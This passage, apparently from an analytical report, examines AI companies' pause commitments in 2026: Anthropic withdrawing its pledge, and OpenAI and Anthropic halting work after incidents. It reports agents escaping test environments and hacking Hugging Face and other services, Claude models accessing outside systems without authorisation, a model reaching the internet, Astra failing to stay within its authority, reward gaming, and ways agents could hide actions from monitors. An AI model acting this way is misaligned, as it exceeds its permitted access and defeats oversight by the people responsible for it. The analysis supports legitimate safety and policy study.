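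Both accounts are retrospective, but Karnofsky's matches what he wrote in October 2023. The accounts suggest that the designers foresaw the trigger and expected governments to be involved by the time it was met. The designers had no settled plan if the industry moved fast and governments did not act, although the promise to pause appeared to cover exactly that situation. Karnofsky's statement that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal helps explain this gap. He says he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected these policies to be so hard to revise.

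#### The pressure on risk assessment

The approaching thresholds also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model to have crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required it to pause or slow down alone. He saw little public benefit to offset that damage. He describes how this created pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, and he felt similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

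This is evidence that people inside Anthropic thought the promise had consequences. If everyone had expected the company to ignore the promise, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have been less threatening. But the finding would also have hurt a company that never intended to pause, because it would have had to break its word publicly. So staff at both Birch and Alder would have reason to hope the tests found nothing.

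Karnofsky concludes that the promise made honest assessment harder, and that Anthropic can describe risks more candidly now that a bad result doesn't oblige it to stop. That is plausible, but Anthropic could have kept the promise and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, as Hubinger's critics had suggested in 2023. Instead it kept the decision for itself and made it easier to admit danger. More honest reports are valuable, but readers may find them easier to ignore than a halt in training.

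### Two ways to read the withdrawal

A sceptic can say that Anthropic kept the promise while it helped to attract staff and required little sacrifice, and removed it when leaders saw a real chance of having to stop. The dates fit this reading. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the company first had its powerful Mythos-class models in February, the month it changed the policy.

But a sceptic has to explain why Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it appeared and before any model had needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also had less conspicuous ways to avoid a pause. It could have written a weak definition of ASL-4, used its existing exception for competitors, or kept declaring that its models were below the thresholds. The sceptic can reply that withdrawing the promise early might still have been the easiest way to avoid a pause, because the alternatives were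 becoming less attractive. Critics were ready to attack a weak definition, the exception required Anthropic to acknowledge danger publicly, and the tests were becoming harder to interpret.

On the sincere reading, Anthropic's leaders took the trigger seriously, came to believe that pausing alone would do harm, and changed a rule they expected to have to obey. Karnofsky says that a company that had made the promise only to look good would probably abandon it when it clearly applied. He thought that changing the rule at the last possible moment would send other companies a worse signal, and that this moment might come relatively soon.

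Anyone who accepts this reading has to explain why Anthropic said nothing publicly about the change for a year. In May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for it, Anthropic published version 2.2 with its "public commitment" intact. Recruits and critics could not know that the person working full-time on the policy wanted to remove its central promise. The kindest explanation is that the company had not yet decided, since Karnofsky describes a long and laborious process, but it could still have said that the promise was under review.

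Anyone who thinks Anthropic was sincere also has to explain why it did not make a smaller binding promise, such as a pause of limited length. Karnofsky says he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for pausing alone, but has very low confidence that he could turn them into a rule. That is a reason not to promise a pause in advance, but a weaker reason not to make simpler promises. Williams and Freund suggested two such promises, minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals and required board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

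The earlier example with invented numbers gives the sincere reading some support. Birch, the company that would have paused, withdrew once the chance of the trigger passed 15%, while Alder withdrew only once it passed 50%. At a 30% chance only Birch would withdraw, but at 60% both would. Nobody has published the leaders' estimate of that chance, so the withdrawal doesn't show which kind of company Anthropic was.

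Karnofsky's description fits Cedar more closely, because Cedar had reason to withdraw once it came to think that pausing alone would be harmful. On this account, the promise was sincere for people who still believed that a pause would avert harm. But Karnofsky leaned towards the opposite view throughout, and wrote in 2026 that he did not expect such a policy to make any frontier company pause or slow down significantly on its own.

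Amodei says that Anthropic later withheld Mythos-class models from general release until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks, and gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, put the delay at four months. Selected partners had access for defensive work in the meantime, so even deployment did not stop completely. In November Anthropic also announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. These delays count against the idea that Anthropic dropped the promise in order to release everything as fast as possible, though they were far shorter than the pause it had wanted to avoid.

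### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In his reply to Karnofsky, Habryka called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He accepted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but wrote that people who predicted it would do so had often been dismissed and insulted. His complaint therefore rests on what employees told him as well as on the policy's text. He welcomed Karnofsky's post as a kind of reckoning with these implicit promises and hoped it would make future conversations less hostile.

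One reply is that readers of the policy had no reason to think it was permanent. The board had been able to amend it since the first version, and Anthropic followed the amendment procedure. Hubinger defended his 2023 comment on similar grounds.

This answers the charge that Anthropic violated its own rules, but it is less convincing to people who relied on the promise. If a right to amend excused every change, the company could never have broken the promise as long as it published a new version first. Karnofsky himself writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". GovAI also found that the company had given this impression and failed to correct it.

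A second reply is that the promise always depended on what competitors did. Karnofsky points to METR's 2023 escape clause as evidence that he had never wanted careful developers to stop while others went ahead. He also writes that Anthropic's policy always contained language about revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The evidence is good for Karnofsky's own views but mixed for Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version contained only the narrow exception for an extreme emergency, and the company added its broader exception for competitors only in October 2024, in a footnote. In the current version, Anthropic writes that the previous policy committed it to safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is closer to what critics believed Anthropic had promised than to the footnote.

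Anthropic did not use the exception either. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed to use the exception, and says this would not obviously have been wrong. He rejected the idea partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also doubted that invoking the exception would alarm anyone. He feared other companies would learn only that they could discard such commitments when they became inconvenient, though critics could draw the same lesson from the withdrawal.

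Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They wrote that, with the promise still in place, Anthropic would have fallen behind if it paused, and would have had an incentive to understate how much risk it was adding if it used the exception. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it would not follow. They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought a pause likely. This makes their view less reassuring about the original promise, because the document lacked the honesty they later welcomed for as long as the company did not intend to follow it.

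The dispute continued in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the withdrawal in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei replied at length. According to Mowshowitz, he conceded that the company could have handled some of the other matters better but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. In response to the broader charge, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's SB 53 and its strict filters on biology questions. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, though he thought that other considerations had forced the company to make several of those decisions.

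## July to September 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic stop some of their work

Five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, it and OpenAI both began to stop parts of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had escaped from a test environment. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that they had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

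Incidents like these led to most of the stoppages in the table. But OpenAI restricted Astra, its next flagship model, because it suspected that the model had reached a threshold at which the company had promised in writing to halt development.

| What stopped | Cause | Length | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Some other research, and work on products | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
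| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same incident and signs of rapid progress | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard | Possible Critical cyber capability | From 7 August, with no single end date | Astra work that met the standard | Each project resumed once it met the standard |
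| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Apparently, products already on sale | Repairs and attempts to break the new defences |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Resumed by 31 August | Use of released models | New rules for outside testers |
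| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same incidents | Several weeks, and longer for some | Other training | Automated monitoring, and manual review for some |

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code for models in training. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided project by project what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Most of the computing power that Astra-class experiments used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures.

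The two-week pause in reinforcement learning fell within this period of disruption. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders could not check it while it was happening. The largest planned run was still on hold. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told TIME, according to Forkast, that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

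OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The length of the delay is unclear because neither of OpenAI's posts gives the large run's original start date. OpenAI described the run as "planned" in August and as "restarted" in September, so it may or may not have begun before the incident.

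One of the new requirements is itself a small conditional pause commitment. Automated systems now check reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An ambiguous result therefore leads to a pause, whereas under the Preparedness Framework a model counts as Critical only if OpenAI judges that it is.

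### The wider pause in September and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The August measures did not block every route to the internet. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and disclosed the pause by 25 September. This pause was broader than the one in July, which had centred on reinforcement learning for models intended for release.

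OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after repairing the faults and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

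OpenAI published its explanation for resuming training, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. Outsiders learned of this pause while it was under way, but could not examine the reasons for ending it until then.

There was some independent scrutiny. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Their ability to find and publish faults was valuable, but the decision to resume remained OpenAI's.

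The company also built a system called the Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November safety statement, explains that the system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project shutting itself down. Like the pause exercises that Anthropic promised in 2025, the Control Room makes stopping easier but does not reduce what the company would lose in a long pause.

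On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI gave up an upgrade and kept its existing flagship.

The Preparedness Framework had no threshold for a model's willingness to stay within its authority. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "Undermining Safeguards" only as a research category, meaning that OpenAI was still developing ways to test for the danger. But by September 2026, OpenAI also required models with Astra's cyber abilities to meet a very high standard of alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra probably had similar abilities. If so, its shelving suggests that a model could fail this standard and that failing had consequences.

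### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July and acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Its models had been running without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a separate incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

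Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It resumed both after introducing new precautions. Evaluators now have to confirm that a test environment is sealed, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and use monitors that can end a test.

Pausing evaluations is an unusual way to slow down, because developers use them to learn whether a model has crossed a threshold. A long halt would have left Anthropic knowing less about its models' dangers while it continued to improve them. The pause in training environments was therefore more significant. A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them. Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a monitor that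 could intervene during training. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an improved monitor.

Anthropic decided for itself when to resume. It was planning an independent review with METR, but had not yet published one. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* pointed out that OpenAI had already released METR's review of OpenAI's incident. In a follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is a problem for any policy that relies on tests to trigger a pause, because a company that learns of a danger only from an incident cannot respond in time.

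The 31 August post presents the pauses as a response to the incidents and does not name the Responsible Scaling Policy. By then, the policy required delays only for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic therefore seems to have stopped this work without a written promise requiring it to.

### Astra and OpenAI's written duty to halt

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its own tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It stopped Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. However, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical.

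It did so on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Willison (2026) quotes the terms, under which a limited set of organisations would get access first and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days.

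#### When the duty began

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which was still in force, required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. If this duty began only when OpenAI formally classified Astra, it began on 1 September. But OpenAI announced the classification together with its judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. On that reading, the duty would have ended as soon as it began, without stopping any work.

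Alternatively, the duty began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, because an attacker who stole the model during the 25 days before its formal classification would have obtained the same abilities. It also matches OpenAI's past conduct, since the company had treated earlier models as High without definitive evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also gives this reading, reporting that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

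On this reading, OpenAI carried out only part of the halt. On 18 August, it wrote that "a significant number of workloads remain paused", but that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements and could continue. OpenAI could reply that the framework required a halt only until it had specified safeguards, and that it had specified them for the work it allowed to continue. The text can be read that way, but OpenAI would then have to move development somewhere more secure rather than halt it.

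Nobody outside OpenAI had clear authority to settle the question. The company had left the duty to halt out of the separate framework it published for regulators. The risk assessment in that framework also applies mainly to released models, and only in some cases to models OpenAI uses internally. Astra was still unreleased in August.

#### The standard arrived with the model

OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for a Critical model beforehand. In 2025, it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra got there first. It defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and on 1 September described what a model with Astra's cyber abilities needed:

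- **Against misuse:** safeguards that robustly prevent attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on well-protected targets.
- **Against the model's own actions:** a very high standard of alignment, with monitoring that can quickly detect and contain harmful behaviour.

These are aims, and OpenAI did not give a minimum score for either. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might catch some of the requests Astra did not refuse. But without a minimum score published in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether a score of 80% would have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra.

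Astra's own behaviour looked better in testing. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had designed this test after the Hugging Face incident, so the result is good evidence that the company had worked on that failure, but weaker evidence about failures it had not yet seen.

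In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mainly when testers told them to try. The day after release, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that safety experts were worried because Astra seemed to do less of its thinking in writing. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, but monitoring was half of its protection against the model's own actions, so this weakness was a reason to doubt that judgment.

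*Path to Astra* therefore set the standard, classified the model and declared that the model had passed on the same day. A company determined to release Astra could have written the standard to fit the model, but a careful company might have produced much the same document, because it is hard to write a standard for abilities no model has had before. OpenAI could have avoided the suspicion that it had written the standard to fit by publishing it in 2025, or by asking an outside body to decide whether Astra met it.

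#### The threshold itself did not change

OpenAI was already planning to revise its framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered the original obsolete for models that can hack by themselves. But on 1 September, OpenAI still quoted the existing framework's two tests for Critical cyber capability and found that Astra met the threshold. It could have raised the threshold first, or argued that success against one browser and one operating system did not amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a claim few outsiders could have disproved.

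The announcement on 7 August is better evidence of good faith than the classification on 1 September. In August, OpenAI admitted a danger before its safeguards were ready, and restricted its work as a result. By September, it was ready to release the model, and the classification caused no further delay. The classification may even have helped sell Astra to customers who wanted a powerful tool for cyber defence.

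### Whether the promises caused the pauses

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it would slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable risk, and that in pausing after the Hugging Face incident "we put this commitment into action". EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, also linked the pause to a commitment to intervene when capabilities outpaced safety. But the commitment is general, with no threshold or list of required safeguards, so OpenAI could have described almost any decision to pause or continue as consistent with it.

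The incident is enough to explain the first stoppage. Agents had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and any company would want to stop that. Suppose a two-week pause would lose Alder 20, while continuing would bring expected losses of 40 from another break-in. Alder would pause even though it breaks promises that are expensive to keep, and even if it had never promised to pause. A pause that protects a company from immediate harm is therefore weak evidence that it would pause to protect other people.

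Public pressure probably did not cause that first shutdown either. OpenAI closed the code service on 20 July, a day before it disclosed its agents' role. It may have expected criticism, though, and criticism may have lengthened the pause. The company had also acted earlier on a problem that had caused no public incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access to the model and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

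Outside events mattered more for Anthropic, which says it started looking because of what OpenAI disclosed. US Representative Casar's office published a letter complaining that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught it. The letter came after Anthropic had announced its changes, so it can't have caused them, but it shows the kind of scrutiny both companies could expect.

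Anthropic had also delayed some of its own work before any of this became public. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. ITPro reported the reassignment alongside the August changes, but Anthropic says it began months earlier. These decisions are evidence that the company would accept delays for safety and security without a written trigger.

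The best evidence that a written threshold changed a company's behaviour comes from the week after 7 August. The restrictions after the Hugging Face incident had affected research on many models, but OpenAI's new restrictions applied to Astra in particular. OpenAI attributes them to evidence that Astra might be Critical under the Preparedness Framework. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models then fell by a further 59.2%. Staff might have restricted such a capable model anyway, especially so soon after a break-in. But the framework had already defined the dangerous level and linked it to stronger safeguards, which gave staff a reason to act on a preliminary result.

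### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese as saying that researchers could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

OpenAI estimated that the ongoing monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A project that needs 1,000 chips to run its models would therefore need about 200 more for monitoring. The estimate excludes computing that the system does not monitor, so it does not mean that OpenAI uses a fifth of all its computing power for monitoring.

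The restrictions on Astra disrupted research less than the fall of 59.2% suggests, because researchers moved much of the computing power to other models, whose share rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that this offset about 85% of the decline.

| | Before the restrictions | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Total computing use in the projects that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. Work on weaker models may be less valuable, and Astra itself fell behind schedule, but a company still loses much less by halting one model than by halting all frontier training, and its overall progress slows much less. OpenAI published the 2% figure itself and concluded that discussions of the pace of AI should consider where the spare computing power goes. A promise to halt "further development" of a single model, like the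 one in its framework, doesn't address how the company uses that computing power.

OpenAI also accepted some commercial loss on Astra. It held back a model that its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At release, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers full use of the model's cyber abilities, and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the limits affected a business it wanted to expand. But OpenAI planned to widen access later. It also never published the release date it would otherwise have chosen, so the 27 days between the warning and the release are only a rough guide to the length of the delay.

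All these pauses were short compared with the one Anthropic's leaders had feared, which could have lasted years. They show that both companies would stop some valuable work for weeks when they knew how to fix the problem. In each case, the company could build the missing protection with more engineering, whereas the strictest safeguards would probably require a scientific discovery.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

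OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation for frontier training runs on 28 September, while its most capable models were still idle. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave.

If every frontier run needed a safety case, a delay in classifying a model like GPT-6.1 Astra would matter less. The requirement would also cover dangers that have no capability threshold, such as Astra's tendency to exceed its authority.

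But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that each new level of capability brings surprises, which make it hard to be as rigorous as older industries. Ryan Greenblatt had doubted in 2025 that companies would produce high-assurance safety cases for the most powerful systems, and OpenAI was proposing something less demanding for now. The value of the documents would depend on who could reject them. If the people who wanted to continue a run also approved its safety case, they could lower the standard when a delay became expensive, just as they could with a threshold.

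OpenAI resumed frontier training three days after making the proposal. In November, according to IT之家, the company said it was using safety cases to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepted that this and its other new measures would slow its releases.

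## September to December 2026: a delayed training run and promises to slow down together

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI systems should become. Anthropic's delay did not depend on what its rivals did, but most of the other restraints the two companies discussed that autumn would work only if rivals accepted them too.

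### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic meant to use the time to strengthen its security and improve the alignment of its models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

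Unlike most of the summer's stoppages, this decision did not follow a break-in, and Anthropic's scaling policy does not seem to have required it.

The delay applied to a single pretraining run. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, points out that Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its research and development. Researchers could therefore keep looking for better methods to use once the run began.

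Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could halve its lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each week of delay may also mean losing as much progress as two weeks would have then.

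Anthropic's share filing of 26 October, the document a company must publish before it sells stock to the public, had already told investors about a delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, according to the filing. This was apparently the same delay, but Anthropic gave a narrower reason for it, which was to protect the model's weights and its own intellectual property from theft. A company that cared only about profit might also wait a month to stop a competitor from copying an expensive new model, so this part of the explanation is weak evidence of Anthropic's concern for other people.

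### Costly signal or publicity?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software developer, argues that the delay was publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. The delay was presented as a risk to investors before the listing and as a sign of responsibility after it. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace in September and two more ten days before the listing.

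The blog's author concedes that a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk, and so believes that Anthropic did move something. This concession is important because a company looking only for good publicity would have had little reason to warn investors, just before asking them for money, that pauses could delay its revenue and leave it behind competitors. The rise in the share price is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Investors had known about the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding it.

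The timing did make the delay easier for Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available for the moment. Google's Argon was still being evaluated, and OpenAI had lost 11 days of training in September and shelved an upgrade to its flagship, so customers had few better alternatives while Anthropic waited. The same six-week delay might have been much harder in the summer, when, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI.

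The filing also contains the best public information on whether Anthropic could afford a longer pause. At the end of June 2026 it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to carry it through a long interruption. But it had also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If spread evenly, the payments come to roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a month, whether or not Anthropic trains anything. It could use the computers for other work if one model were delayed, but a halt to all training would leave many of them idle. These contracts therefore make a promise to stop less believable than pause-friendly ones would.

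The founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders cannot easily force the company to resume. The decision to extend the delay remains with the founders, who say they are worried about the risks, and few people could make them extend it.

The six-week delay was a real but modest sacrifice, one that even Alder might make for the goodwill. An extension in January would be more informative, because Anthropic would give up time it had not planned to lose while rivals caught up. But Amodei has not said how sufficient progress would be measured, so if training starts on time, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic met its standard or relaxed it.

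### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

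The rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei distinguishes everyday uses, such as writing code that filters data, from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He considers the full version dangerous and thinks it may soon be possible. He proposes that legislation require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

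Suppose a new model would let Anthropic's researchers work twice as fast as they do with the old one. During the 14-day wait, they make 14 days' worth of progress at the old speed. The same progress would have taken seven days with the new model, so the wait sets them back seven days. If the new model made them only 10% faster, they would lose little more than one day. The rule therefore slows progress most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is also when the danger is greatest.

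Lifland estimated the effect of each measure with his group's forecasting model. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he made the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
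| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Although the delay made headlines, it would slow dangerous progress less than the 14-day rule would if Anthropic followed the rule for years. The delay may still have set back Anthropic's business by more than two or three days, because a product can be weeks late while the research behind it continues.

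The 14-day rule conflicts with Anthropic's commercial plans. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A wait that noticeably slowed this work would therefore be a serious sacrifice. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and a project to make a model more reliable could easily make it more capable too. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but that he does not say anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a record of how staff used the model.

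### From a staff letter to a shared proposal

In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter about slowing down. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes it as a call to prepare to "potentially" pace the frontier. People then argued about when slowing down would be prudent and whether to prepare for it. Many grew more alarmed as they learned the details of the Hugging Face attack.

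The letter somewhat reduces the earlier worry that staff would resist a pause, since some of them evidently wanted the option. But an employee gives up much less by supporting preparation than by supporting a halt to her own project.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside assessors continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its stated safety practices.
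- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz wrote that its share filing took the same position, and concluded that the company would do nothing more to limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry did.

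Amodei said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because he had seen from the Hugging Face attack what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now thought that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

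This is compatible with Anthropic's 2023 promise, which was to pause only once models became dangerous. Withdrawing that promise in February 2026 does look badly timed, since Amodei became convinced only months later that the industry had to slow down. However, he uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that a company has done so, rather than halting training.

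That week, Altman told staff that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other companies, but that competitors might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). After Amodei's essay, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators.

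#### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

Altman and Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit the gap between superintelligent AI and people, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

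The second principle is a conditional pause commitment for the whole industry. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on this measure, which puts it at a small competitive disadvantage because the information is useful to competitors.

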